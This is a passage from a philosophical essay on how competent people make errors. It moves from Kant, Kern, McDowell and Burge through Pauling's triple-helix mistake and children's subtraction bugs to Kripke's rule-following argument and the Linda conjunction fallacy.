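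Immanuel Kant gives a similar account without relying on God's goodness. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A293–4/B349–51), he argues that no force of nature departs from its own laws when left to itself, so the understanding would judge correctly on its own. The senses do not err either, because they do not judge. Error arises when sensibility, our capacity to receive impressions, influences the understanding without our noticing, so that we mistake something about ourselves for a feature of the object. Kant compares this to a moving body, which would move in a straight line on its own but follows a curve when another force acts on it.

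It matters that the influence goes unnoticed. Kant remarks a few pages later that even an astronomer cannot stop the moon from looking larger as it rises, though this does not deceive him. An expert may have the same impression as everyone else and still judge correctly, because she knows it is misleading.

The comparison with a moving body depends on two meanings of "law". The law of inertia describes what a body does when no force acts on it. The laws of good reasoning describe how people ought to judge, which may not be how they judge when nothing disturbs them. A calm, attentive student may wrongly reason that since ventricular rhythms usually look broad, a broad rhythm must be ventricular. Kant can insist that some hidden influence led the student astray, but the only evidence for this influence is the mistake itself. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) quotes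 Kieran Setiya, who asks why we should regard our failures in practical thought as "mere perturbations" of an otherwise ideal system.

### Kern's capacity for knowledge

Andrea Kern's *Sources of Knowledge* (published in German in 2006 and in English in 2017) develops Kant's idea into a theory of knowledge. She begins with what she calls the paradox of knowledge, which Longworth (2018) quotes and examines in *Kern on Knowledge and Fallible Capacity*. Nobody can know something false, so it seems an experience that gives us knowledge must guarantee that our judgement is true. But people make mistakes, so it also seems the experience must be compatible with the judgement being false.

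Many epistemologists resolve the paradox by giving up the guarantee, but Kern keeps it. *Sources of Knowledge* (Hazlett, 2017), a review of her book, gives the example of perceiving that there is a tree in the quad. You could not perceive this unless there was a tree there, so your perceiving it guarantees that your belief is true. Kern attributes such cases to a rational capacity for knowledge. *Trouble with Knowledge* (Bakhurst, 2018) explains her view that when all goes well, we can explain why someone knows simply by saying that they exercised this capacity, but that to explain an error we must also mention the unfavourable circumstances that kept the capacity from succeeding. Kern does not deny that people use the capacity when they err. Bakhurst quotes her description of a spectrum that runs from "perfect actualizations" to many kinds of failed ones. But on her account the capacity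 by itself never explains why an actualization failed.

Kern also argues that a competence cannot fail in favourable circumstances. If it could, she says, its success on any occasion would be a matter of luck, and knowledge is not a matter of luck. Hazlett replies that expert shooters might hit the target nine times out of ten under ideal conditions, and that we would not say they hit it only by luck.

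The reply looks even stronger if we compare the expert with a beginner who hits the target once in ten shots under the same conditions. If every hit is lucky because it might have been a miss, the expert's hits are as lucky as the beginner's, and we cannot explain why she has nine times as many. Kern could answer that skill explains the expert's high rate but not why a particular shot hit the target. But skill can explain a single success without guaranteeing it, as when an archer hits the target with a well-aimed shot that a gust of wind could have spoiled.

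Longworth, who agrees with much of Kern's book, questions whether human fallibility creates the paradox at all. He cites Austin's point that mistaking one thing for another does not show that the two are impossible to tell apart. The person may have been careless, be bad at telling such things apart, or have had too little practice. In Longworth's example, a drinker's experience of a Haut-Médoc guarantees the truth of the judgement that it is a Haut-Médoc, but he judges it to be a wine from Aconcagua instead.

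The cardiologist may have been in the same position. If the man's tracing showed a sign that only ventricular tachycardia produces, her evidence settled the diagnosis and she still got it wrong. Longworth describes such errors as faulty exercises of the capacity for judgement. This is a difficulty for the disturbance view, because carelessness and lack of practice are shortcomings in an ability or in how someone uses it, and are not obviously outside forces.

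He also helps Kern on one point. Although a severely drunk person may be unable to tell that he is not sober, a sober person can tell that he is not severely drunk. So we may be able to recognise our successes even though we cannot always recognise our errors while making them. The exhausted cardiologist at four in the morning may have no idea that she is reading badly, but she may still be able to tell, after a night's sleep, that she is reading well.

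Longworth also questions Kern's claim that using a rational capacity typically manifests a decision about what the capacity requires in the circumstances. Someone who hears a sentence in a language she speaks well cannot choose whether to understand it, and Longworth thinks that perceptual judgement and recognition also seem to work automatically. This question applies to Descartes as well. An experienced cardiologist recognises many rhythms at a glance, so if she misidentifies one, there may have been no moment at which her will went beyond her intellect.

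Bakhurst objects to Kern's use of the word "perfect". If exercises of a capacity lie along a spectrum, some should be successful but less than perfect, and he suggests "adequate" instead. This correction creates a problem for the disturbance view. A cardiologist may glance too briefly at one part of a tracing and still reach the right diagnosis, because the rest of the tracing makes it obvious. An equally hasty glance at the next tracing leads her to the wrong diagnosis, so haste alone cannot explain why she succeeded once and failed once.

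### One source for knowledge and error

The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach wrote in 1905 that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources, and that only success distinguishes them. *The “Science” of Human Error*, a University of New Mexico page from a course on patient safety, quotes this remark and one by the psychologist James Reason, who held that recurrent kinds of error come from useful mental processes.

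Mach's claim about sources is more plausible than his claim that only success distinguishes knowledge from error. A wrong procedure can lead to a right result, and we can often find the fault in the procedure before we know the result.

Tyler Burge gives the common-source view a more detailed basis in perceptual psychology, the science of how sensory stimulation leads to perception. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, explains Burge's argument with the example of a desert walker who sees an oasis in one case and, in another, seems to see one but there is only a mirage. Suppose exactly the same pattern of light reaches the walker's eyes in both cases. According to Burge's Proximality Principle, the same stimulation produces the same type of perceptual state if the perceiver's psychological condition is the same and nothing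 malfunctions or interferes. The walker is therefore in the same type of perceptual state both times, although the perception is accurate only once.

The retina registers a two-dimensional image that many different arrangements of objects could produce. The visual system relies on built-in biases to select one of them. These biases usually give the right result in a normal environment, but they can also mislead. Depth perception from two eyes has little precision beyond ten metres, so without landmarks a person standing still cannot tell a chair fifteen metres away from a larger chair at twenty.

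Burge's principle applies only where there is no malfunction or interference, so the mirage is an error that occurs without either. A visual system without these biases might not mistake the mirage for an oasis, but it also could not pick out a real oasis from the ambiguous light. The hot air did disturb the light, as someone who holds the disturbance view could point out, but it did not disturb the walker's visual system, which worked just as it does when it gets things right.

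Burge aimed this argument at *disjunctivism*, the view that successful perceptions and misperceptions differ in some relevant kind. The name comes from describing an apparent perception with an "either/or": either the person perceives how things are, or it only seems to her that she does. John McDowell, one of Kern's main influences, holds a version of this view. In Goldhaber's summary, Burge combines three claims that cannot all be true:

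1. The same stimulation can lead to both successful and unsuccessful perceptions.
2. The same stimulation produces the same type of perceptual state.
3. Successful and unsuccessful perceptions share no type of perceptual state.

Burge takes psychology to support the claims about stimulation, so he rejects the claim that successful and unsuccessful perceptions share no type of state.

In *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)*, McDowell (2013) replies that he never denied that successful and unsuccessful perceptions have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* also notes that disjunctivists do not in general deny this. Goldhaber defends this kind of position by arguing that psychologists and philosophers classify perceptual states for different purposes. McDowell classifies them by how well they justify a belief, but the psychologists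 Goldhaber surveys do not. Similarly, a chemist studying ink and paper may count a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery as the same kind of object, but a bank will accept only the genuine one.

McDowell thinks that Burge misunderstands what it means for a capacity to be fallible. Burge reasons that because our perceptual competences are fallible, even a successful perception gives us grounds that don't guarantee truth. In a lecture published in 2011, McDowell compares perception with the ability to sink eight-foot putts. Even the best golfers miss some, but when they succeed, they really do sink the putt. Similarly, someone who sees an oasis has it in view, and nobody can have an oasis in view where there is none. She can still be wrong about whether she is seeing an oasis or only seems to be, and *Resolute Disjunctivism* (Conant 2025) quotes a passage in which McDowell says so.

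McDowell's defence did not persuade Burge. In the abstract of *Disjunctivism Again* (2011), Burge says his central objection is to McDowell's claim that perceptual psychology is irrelevant, and he repeats the charge that McDowell makes perception too intellectual.

McDowell's reply supports Kern more than it supports the disturbance view. If he is right, a fallible capacity can guarantee truth when its exercise succeeds, as Kern says. But his reply does not show that something must disturb the capacity whenever it fails. He can accept that the walker's visual system worked in the same way in both cases. Burge's argument also leaves us able to explain why the walker was right once and wrong once, since there was water in one case and not in the other. A judgement can come from the perceiver's own abilities even though its truth depends on something outside her.

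The mirage is also an unusual error, because the walker's visual evidence was the same as in the successful case. An expert's evidence often differs between the cases she gets right and the ones she gets wrong, as the two wines tasted different in Longworth's example. Burge's argument does not explain why someone misses a difference that she can detect.

### The fumbled catch

Frost proposes an explanation for such errors. A baseball player catches an easy high ball. The next ball is just as easy, and she positions herself the same way, but she drops it. The conditions were right for catching, and she still had the ability. Perhaps she let her glove hand fall slightly as she checked third base and could not raise it in time.

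Frost distinguishes a *mistake* from two other ways of failing to catch a ball. In *prevention*, something stops the player from using her ability at all, as when someone keeps her from getting near the ball. In *interference*, something interrupts her while she is using it, such as a push or a sudden heart attack. In a mistake, the failure comes from how she used the ability. Frost calls this an imperfect exercise of the ability, in which she organised what she was doing in a way that ruled out success.

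This account keeps the premise that success defines a capacity. The player has an ability to catch balls, not an ability to catch or drop them. But Frost rejects the premise that a capacity explains only successes. When we add up a column of figures and get it wrong, we seem to be using the same power of adding, not some other power that produces errors. Aristotle had already argued that a single capacity can have opposite results. A doctor can use medical knowledge to heal or to harm, although we understand it as knowledge of health. On Aristotle's account, the doctor's desire determines which happens, whereas a player can drop an easy ball without wanting to.

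What counts as interference depends partly on what the skill includes. Frost says that a sudden gust may excuse a golfer, but that a golfer should allow for the prevailing wind and ignore most distractions. Similarly, if reading tracings well includes checking for signs that the patient moved during the recording, a cardiologist who overlooks those signs has made a mistake, even though she couldn't control the movement. The movement would count as interference only if it left no such signs.

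Frost also offers a way to tell mistakes from interference. If the failure was a mistake, we should in principle be able to explain how the person's own activity ruled out success, as a coach can point to the lowered glove. Without such an explanation, we should suspect that something interfered or that the conditions were wrong. This test is harder to apply to Austin's missed putt, because it is unclear whether the tiny wrist movement was part of how the golfer putted or something that happened to him as he putted.

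### Where an error can enter

Ernest Sosa, whose idea of fallible competence Kern was attacking, divides a complete competence into three parts. The *seat* is the person's lasting basis for the ability, whether innate or acquired. The *shape* is the condition she is in at the time, and the *situation* is her surroundings. A good driver who is asleep or drunk still has the seat of her driving competence but isn't in the right shape. If she is sober and alert but the road is icy, she isn't in the right situation.

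These conditions help identify who might be responsible for an error. If the cardiologist believes that stable patients cannot have ventricular tachycardia, the defect is in the seat, and her teachers may share the blame. If she is exhausted, the defect is in her shape, and the blame may fall on the hospital that set her schedule, or on her if she stayed up late for no good reason. If the referring doctor left a past heart attack out of the notes, the defect is in the situation, and the blame is probably his. Not every defect in the seat is a failure of understanding, though, since a surgeon with a permanent tremor may understand an operation perfectly but be unable to perform it.

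Hazlett's example of an expert shooter shows that these conditions do not account for every error. She has trained for years, is alert and shoots in ideal conditions, but still misses one shot in ten. On the disturbance view, her misses come from an unnoticed defect in her seat, shape or situation. Sosa can allow that a complete competence sometimes fails even without such a defect. On Frost's account, the error might also have come from how she used her competence on that occasion.

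### Pauling's triple helix

A famous error by Linus Pauling is a good test of these views, because he understood structural chemistry about as well as anyone of his time. In 1951, he, Robert Corey and Herman Branson published the alpha helix, a coiled structure that turned out to be common in proteins. Pauling had found it in 1948 by drawing a protein chain on paper and folding it. His method was to work out which shapes the known rules of chemical bonding allowed, build a model, and compare it with X-ray photographs.

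In late November 1952, he began applying this method to DNA. He and Corey finished a paper by the end of December, and it appeared in February 1953. They proposed three chains wound around one another, with the phosphate groups packed together in the centre and the bases pointing outwards. In their model, hydrogen atoms on the phosphate groups formed the bonds that held the chains together.

James Watson read the manuscript in Cambridge and noticed, as he recounts in *The Double Helix* (1968), that the phosphate groups in the model still had hydrogen atoms they should have lost. DNA is an acid, and acids give up hydrogen ions in water. About half of DNA's phosphate groups keep their hydrogen at a pH near 1, and the proportion falls roughly tenfold with each unit of pH above that, so at a neutral pH of 7 only about one group in a million keeps it. Without their hydrogens, the groups are negatively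 charged and repel one another, so they would have pushed the centre of Pauling's molecule apart.

Pauling later blamed poor data. He had relied on old X-ray photographs by William Astbury, which mixed the patterns of two forms of DNA, and had not seen Rosalind Franklin's much sharper ones. He had also overlooked how much water the samples contained, which affected his calculation of the number of chains. In Sosa's terms, this explanation puts the defect in Pauling's situation. It explains fairly well why he proposed three chains instead of two. But a chemist can know that DNA is an acid without seeing an X-ray photograph, so poor data explain the hydrogens only by leading him to a structure that needed something to hold it together.

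Thomas Hager, Pauling's biographer, blames hurry and hubris, both of which affect what Sosa calls shape. Pauling did work quickly. He and Corey went from first calculations to a finished paper in about five weeks. If haste was the whole explanation, more time should have helped. Yet in February 1953 Pauling wrote to his son Peter that he was refining the positions of the atoms because the structure was so tightly packed, and he still kept the hydrogens. This is only weak evidence against haste, because by then he had committed himself in print and may have found it harder to reconsider.

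Pauling's overconfidence is difficult to separate from his ability. He had good reason to trust his method, because it had given him the alpha helix. That structure had seemed to conflict with the X-ray evidence. The coil rose 5.4 ångströms with each turn (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), whereas photographs of hair showed a repeat of 5.1. Pauling hesitated over the discrepancy but published before anyone had explained it. He and Francis Crick separately worked out that the difference arose because the coils in hair wind around one another. A chemist unwilling to go beyond the X-ray evidence would probably not have published the triple helix, but he might not have published the alpha helix in 1951 either.

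Watson and Crick's work also supports the common-source view. They had taken up model-building from Pauling, and in 1951 they too built a model of DNA with three chains and the phosphates in the centre. Franklin quickly showed them that it was wrong. In 1953, the same method led them to the double helix. Watson had first tried to pair the bases using incorrect chemical forms from textbooks, a basic error that a colleague, Jerry Donohue, corrected before they published.

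But boldness explains only part of Pauling's failure with DNA. He had been just as bold about the alpha helix, but stricter about the chemistry. We can ask of each thing that contributed to the failure whether removing it would also have prevented his successes. Removing his willingness to go beyond the data probably would have, since he needed it to find the alpha helix. Checking the charges on the phosphate groups would not have, and it would have been in keeping with his own method. Researchers in Cambridge had missed the alpha helix in 1950 partly because they ignored a chemical rule that keeps part of the protein chain flat, and Pauling had found it partly because he insisted on that rule.

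The disturbance view is hard to apply to this lapse. Haste or pride could have disturbed Pauling's judgement, but he had hurried and been proud on other occasions without forgetting that an acid loses hydrogen. Frost's account fits better. Pauling used the ability that had led him to the alpha helix, but used it badly, because he built the structure around a bond he had not checked. He had taught the relevant chemistry for years, so the error did not come from a gap in his knowledge. He also needed the hydrogens to hold the three chains together, which probably made him less inclined to question them.

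## Competence, performance and errors that form a pattern

Pauling had taught for years that acids lose hydrogen, and then he built a model of an acid that kept it. Linguists and psychologists describe this kind of gap by distinguishing *competence*, the knowledge or capacity a person has, from *performance*, what the person does with it on a particular occasion. The distinction lets us say that a competent person performed badly. But we could say that after any error, so we need evidence of competence. Many people look for it in the pattern of the errors. Scattered errors suggest lapses, while errors that recur in the same form suggest that the person is following a wrong rule.

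### A speaker lost in a long sentence

The distinction between competence and performance, in this form, comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defines competence as the speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the use of the language in actual situations. On his view, linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits or distraction. Real speakers abandon sentences and change their plans halfway through, so a recording of their speech does not directly reflect what they know.

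Most people get lost in the sentence "The nurse who the doctor who the patient trusted trained resigned", but the rules of English allow it. We can add a clause about the nurse to "The nurse resigned" to get "The nurse who the doctor trained resigned". Adding the same kind of clause about the doctor gives the difficult sentence. Chomsky, who has an example with the same structure, calls such sentences grammatical but not very acceptable. An acceptable sentence, in his sense, is one that people find natural and understand at once, without pencil and paper.

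Chomsky attributes the difficulty to the limits of memory. A reader has to remember the nurse, the doctor and the patient until the first verb arrives, then match the verbs to them in reverse order. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also has three clauses, but it is easy because each verb comes soon after its subject. Chomsky adds that a clause inside another clause of the same type seems harder than other kinds of nesting. He suggests that the mental procedure for analysing such a clause may be difficult to start again while it is still running.

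We have good reasons to accept this excuse for the reader who gets lost. She understands the sentence when it has one clause fewer, she can usually work out the full version on paper, and we know independently that memory is limited. A doctor might have the same excuse if she loses track of six findings that a nurse reads aloud but interprets them correctly when they are written down.

But nearly every speaker of English gets lost at the same place, so the lost reader's error is not random. Chomsky's list of what a theory of competence leaves out includes errors of both kinds, "random or characteristic". An error that forms a pattern may therefore still belong to performance.

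### Wrong rules in arithmetic

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses the difference between random and systematic errors in section 143 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil learning to write the natural numbers in order. The pupil may occasionally put a number in the wrong place, or he may make a systematic mistake, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 and so on. Wittgenstein writes that when the mistake is systematic, we are tempted to say the pupil has misunderstood us. But he adds that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of mistake.

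It is reasonable to suspect that a pupil who makes a long, regular pattern of mistakes has misunderstood, because lapses of attention rarely produce one. If a distracted pupil had a one in ten chance of swapping any given pair of numbers, he would swap ten pairs in a row only once in ten billion tries. Wittgenstein's warning that there is no sharp distinction between random and systematic mistakes is also reasonable. A single swapped pair could come from a lapse or from a wrong rule, and if we allow complicated enough rules, some rule will fit any list of answers.

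In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a study that looked for wrong rules in children's subtraction. Schoenfeld (1982) describes their method in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*. They borrowed the word "bug" from programming. A program with one small bug still runs and often gives correct answers, but it goes wrong in the same way whenever it reaches the faulty step. Brown and Burton broke correct subtraction into steps, such as comparing two digits or borrowing from the next column. For each step, they thought of plausible mistakes and worked out the answers each would produce. They could then compare those answers with a child's.

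One wrong answer is seldom enough to show which mistake a child is making. A child who says that 143 − 28 is 125, rather than 115, may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Or he may be adding ten to the 3 when he borrows but forgetting to take one from the 4. The problem 142 − 28 distinguishes the two mistakes, because the first gives 126 and the second gives 124 (the correct answer is 114). A diagnosis becomes convincing when it correctly predicts the child's wrong answers to problems he has not yet tried.

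Brown and Burton examined the answers of 1,325 pupils to a test of 15 subtractions. On more than 20 per cent of the answer sheets, every answer was exactly what one of their bugs would produce. Another 20 per cent or so fitted a bug closely but not perfectly. One group of 107 pupils had got 9 of the 15 problems right. They all had a faulty procedure for borrowing from zero, and had missed all six problems that required such borrowing. These pupils were missing one part of subtraction, although a mark of 60 per cent suggests a patchy grasp of the whole.

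Adults easily mistake such an error for carelessness. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For much of the school year, his teacher thought he was answering at random. In one word problem, he correctly saw that he had to add 2,975 and 1,828, but he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

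Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half the children analysed. Some of those children may have had no consistent rule, and others may have followed one that was missing from the programs' list of bugs. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, try to avoid depending on a list by having a program infer from pupils' answers how they have wrongly combined basic skills.

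Wrong rules also change. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn describes "bug migration", in which one bug replaces another within a short time. Researchers had expected this because of Repair Theory, which Brown and VanLehn developed to predict pupils' systematic errors. According to the theory, a pupil who reaches a step he cannot perform improvises a way past it. A child who does not know how to borrow from zero might write 0 in that column on Monday and copy the bottom digit on Thursday. Both errors come from the same gap in his understanding, so someone can fail to understand something without following any one wrong rule for long.

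People can also make systematic errors about something they understand. Schoenfeld describes research by John Clement, Jack Lochhead and Elliot Soloway on students who had to turn sentences into equations. If a university has six times as many students as professors, the equation is S = 6P, but many students wrote 6S = P. Across four such problems, more than four-fifths of the wrong answers reversed the letters. Yet the same students solved more than 95 per cent of a set of ordinary algebra and ratio problems.

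The researchers then gave a similar sentence to 17 professional engineers, each with at least ten years' experience, on the first day of a programming course. Only 9 wrote the correct equation. The next day, without any discussion of the first problem, the engineers had to write a program to calculate the number of beer drinkers at a party from the number of people drinking spirits. All 17 got the ratio right. The group was small and the two problems differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is unlikely that all 17 would have succeeded on the second day if some of them could not relate two quantities. Writing a program probably made them think about calculating one number from the other, whereas the sentence had led some of them to copy its words into symbols in order.

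### Kripke's objection

The boy who wrote down only the carried digits made mistakes in addition, but he followed his own rule perfectly. We normally say he meant to add and got it wrong. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks what makes such a claim true.

Suppose a girl has added many numbers, but never one as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she meant addition.

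One natural answer is that she was disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, including ones she had not yet added. Kripke replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A man might tend to forget to carry when a column of figures is long. If by "plus" he means whatever operation matches the answers he is disposed to give, he means a strange operation that produces his wrong totals, and he never makes a mistake in performing it.

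Someone who uses a person's dispositions to explain what he means will want to set the person's errors aside and count only the answers he would give when nothing goes wrong. But we recognise his errors by comparing his answers with the sum, and the sum is the right standard only if he means addition. The explanation therefore assumes what it was supposed to explain. The same difficulty arises for anyone who describes a person's competence by leaving out errors. Chomsky treats dispositions only as evidence of an underlying mental reality, but a mechanism in the head can also produce wrong answers, so we would still have to say which of its answers are errors.

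Simon Blackburn, in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), replies that Kripke considers too few dispositions. The man who forgets to carry is also disposed to check his total, perhaps by adding the column again from the bottom or by counting, and to withdraw it if the results disagree. Once we include these dispositions, we can identify some of his errors as the answers he would give up after checking, without needing to know the right answers ourselves.

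Blackburn's reply gives us a useful test for slips but does not fully answer Kripke. Austin's golfer, who kicks himself after missing a short putt, similarly rejects his own performance. The reply works less well for systematic errors. The boy who writes down only the carried digits may repeat the calculation ten times and get the same total. If he counted beans instead, he would get a different total, but we would still have to decide whether his written method or his counting showed what he meant. Correction by other people doesn't settle it either, since a timid pupil may give up a right answer when a teacher frowns. And nobody has any disposition to add two numbers too long to read in a lifetime, although we think "plus" has a definite meaning for them too.

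Teachers can manage without a full answer to Kripke's objection. Brown and Burton already knew the right answers to subtraction problems, so they did not have to study children to discover what subtraction is. In cardiology, the patient's heart determines whether a reading is right, whatever the cardiologist is disposed to say. The objection is more damaging where the standard of correctness comes from the competence of the people we are judging. Grammar seems to be like this, since only the competence of English speakers makes a string of words an English sentence. One philosopher argued that reasoning is like this too.

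### Cohen's defence of human reasoning

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists found that intelligent adults fail some simple tests of reasoning. *Reason and Rationality* describes a pessimistic interpretation of such results, on which ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple shortcuts instead. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), argues that no experiment could show this. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument before attacking it. In outline, it runs:

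1. We justify principles of good reasoning by people's intuitions about particular inferences. The correct theory is the simplest set of principles that agrees with most of these intuitions, and a few exceptions do not refute it.
2. A psychological theory of reasoning competence describes people's ability to form those same intuitions.
3. Psychologists must build their theory from the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way.
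4. So the competence that psychologists describe will match the principles of good reasoning exactly.
5. So when people in an experiment depart from those principles, their competence is not at fault.

Cohen accepts that people often reason badly, but he attributes their errors to performance, as a linguist does with a slip of the tongue. He thinks that if psychologists did discover a different competence, we would have a reason to revise our principles.

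The claim that principles rest on intuitions has some merit. If someone doubts a rule of logic, we usually defend it by showing that it gives the right results in clear cases, and we recognise those results as right because they seem right to us. It is hard to see how logic could have started from anything else.

Stich objects that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence. French and Korean speakers know different grammars, and even English speakers' grammars differ. People may also differ in how they reason, and we can find out only through research. Differences between grammars aren't a problem, because nobody has to decide whether French or Korean is correct. But if two people have different reasoning competences, Cohen's method produces two sets of principles, and he has to say which is right.

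He could say that each set of principles is right for the person who has it, but then a foolish inference would count as good for anyone whose competence allowed it. Or he could say that the majority's set is right. Stich answers that most people probably neglect regression, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A trainee who reads tracings exceptionally well one week will probably do a little worse the next, even if her ability is unchanged. People who expect her to do just as well are reasoning badly, even if they are the majority. Stich suggests that when we criticise an inference, we defer to the competence of experts in the relevant kind of reasoning. If he is right, the principles rest on the intuitions of a few people, and everyone else's competence may fall short of them.

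Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason* (1996), attacks a different part of the argument. He distinguishes narrow reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles only to intuitions about particular inferences, from a wide version that also takes account of our other theories, including philosophical and scientific ones. Stein thinks the wide version is the right way to justify principles of reasoning. But those other theories need not be part of anyone's reasoning competence, so the principles we end up with may differ from the ones people have in their heads, and we need experiments to find out whether they do.

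Stein's objection is more fundamental than the objection about variety. Even if everybody had the same competence, that competence could still conflict with principles we had other reasons to accept. Probability provides an example.

### The Linda problem

The *conjunction rule* states that two things cannot be more probable together than either of them is alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). The rule follows from the fact that B can happen with A or without it:

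P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

No probability is less than zero, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A and B). If ten women in a hundred are bank tellers, at most ten can be feminist bank tellers.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow this rule. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent of the students chose the second answer, which breaks the conjunction rule.

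Carelessness alone cannot explain this result. If all 142 students had paid no attention and guessed, about 71 would have been wrong. About 121 were wrong, so something must have drawn them towards the wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman think that people judge the probability by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. To check this, they had other students rank eight statements about Linda by resemblance. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

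The researchers also varied the question and the training of the people who answered it.

| Respondents | Task | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates without statistics | Rank eight statements by probability | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students with at least one statistics course | Rank eight statements by probability | 90% |
| Doctoral students with advanced courses in probability and decision theory | Rank eight statements by probability | 85% |
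| Undergraduates without statistics | Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Social science graduate students with several statistics courses | Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 36% |

In the ranking task, training made almost no difference. The doctoral students must have known the conjunction rule, and most of them could probably have proved it, but 85 per cent broke it in their rankings. The two critical statements were among eight, so the students may not have noticed that one included the other. In the rating task, training seems to have helped a great deal, though the graduate students differed from the undergraduates in more than their statistics courses. Tversky and Kahneman's interviews help explain the difference. In the simpler tasks, trained and untrained people both generally noticed that the group of bank tellers included the feminist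 bank tellers, but only the trained people saw what this meant for the probabilities.

The same wrong answer can therefore have different explanations. The doctoral students' error looks like a slip, even though it was systematic, because they knew the rule and failed to use it. For many of the undergraduates, the error looks more like a failure of understanding. In another version, 58 undergraduates read an argument from the conjunction rule and one that Linda resembled a feminist more than a bank teller, and 65 per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman report that untrained people generally accept the rule when it is stated in the abstract. They argue that fully understanding a principle includes knowing when it overrides competing considerations. By that standard, someone can state a rule correctly and still not fully understand it.

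Medical expertise did not protect doctors from errors about probability. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 specialists in internal medicine descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and rarely causes partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank the combination of shortness of breath and partial paralysis as more probable than partial paralysis, although two symptoms together cannot be more probable than either one of them. Across five such problems, they broke this rule 91 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers showed another group of doctors their errors on the same questions, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended the answers. The doctors' grasp of lung disease may have been excellent, since they were right that partial paralysis is unusual. They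 misjudged the probability of two symptoms together, and we have to decide whether that judgement belongs to medicine before we can say whether they erred as medical experts.

The doctors' dismay fits Cohen's view that the competence was present and the performance faulty. So does Dawes's (2000) finding, in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, that people are much better at recognising rational conclusions than at reaching them on their own. But not everyone recognises an error when they see it. Stich describes an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird with four half-covered cards. People had to say which cards they needed to uncover to check whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The correct answer was the card with a circle on the left and the card without one on the right. Only 5 of 128 university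 students got this right, fewer than the 8 expected if they had picked at random among the 16 possible combinations of cards. Many people who had asked for only the card with a circle on the left kept insisting that it was enough, even after they uncovered the other one and agreed that it broke the rule.

The Linda problem also creates a difficulty for the first step of Cohen's argument. If principles must agree with most people's intuitions, the intuition of 85 per cent of respondents should count against the conjunction rule. He can reply that the rule agrees with many other intuitions, and that we should treat this one as an exception. That is a good reason to keep the rule. But a psychologist who wants to predict what people will find probable cannot treat an intuition this common and regular as an exception. The two theories would then have to handle the same data differently, which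 the third step denies.

### Whether the question was misleading

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks many of the people who gave the "wrong" answer were not reasoning badly. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "well supported by what you have told me", and these meanings do not have to obey the conjunction rule. People also expect a speaker to tell them things for a reason, so if a researcher describes Linda's politics at length, a listener may sensibly assume the question is about how well each statement fits the description. Gigerenzer adds that on some views of probability, the rule applies only to how often things happen in a large group, and so does not apply to one woman's job.

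He recommends asking instead how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. When Klaus Fiedler (1988) asked a question of this kind, the share of people who broke the rule fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten. This suggests that most people can see that one group includes the other when the question directs their attention to the groups, just as the engineers could handle ratios when they had to write a program.

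The original answers may not all have been misunderstandings. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out several readings of the question that would make those answers reasonable. Some people might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, so one version added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Fewer people broke the rule, but 57 per cent still did. Another version asked which statement people would bet on to win ten dollars, without mentioning probability, and 56 per cent chose the bet that could not be more likely to win.

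The results of a dice game are even harder to explain by the wording of the question. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students could win 25 dollars if a sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same but with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, the shorter one does too, so the shorter one is the better choice. But the longer one has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more typical of the die. Among students playing for real money, 65 per cent chose it. The question did not use the word "probable" or describe a person's character. So Gigerenzer's explanation probably accounts for a good part of the original 85 per cent, but not for the whole tendency to judge by resemblance.

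### Errors that go together

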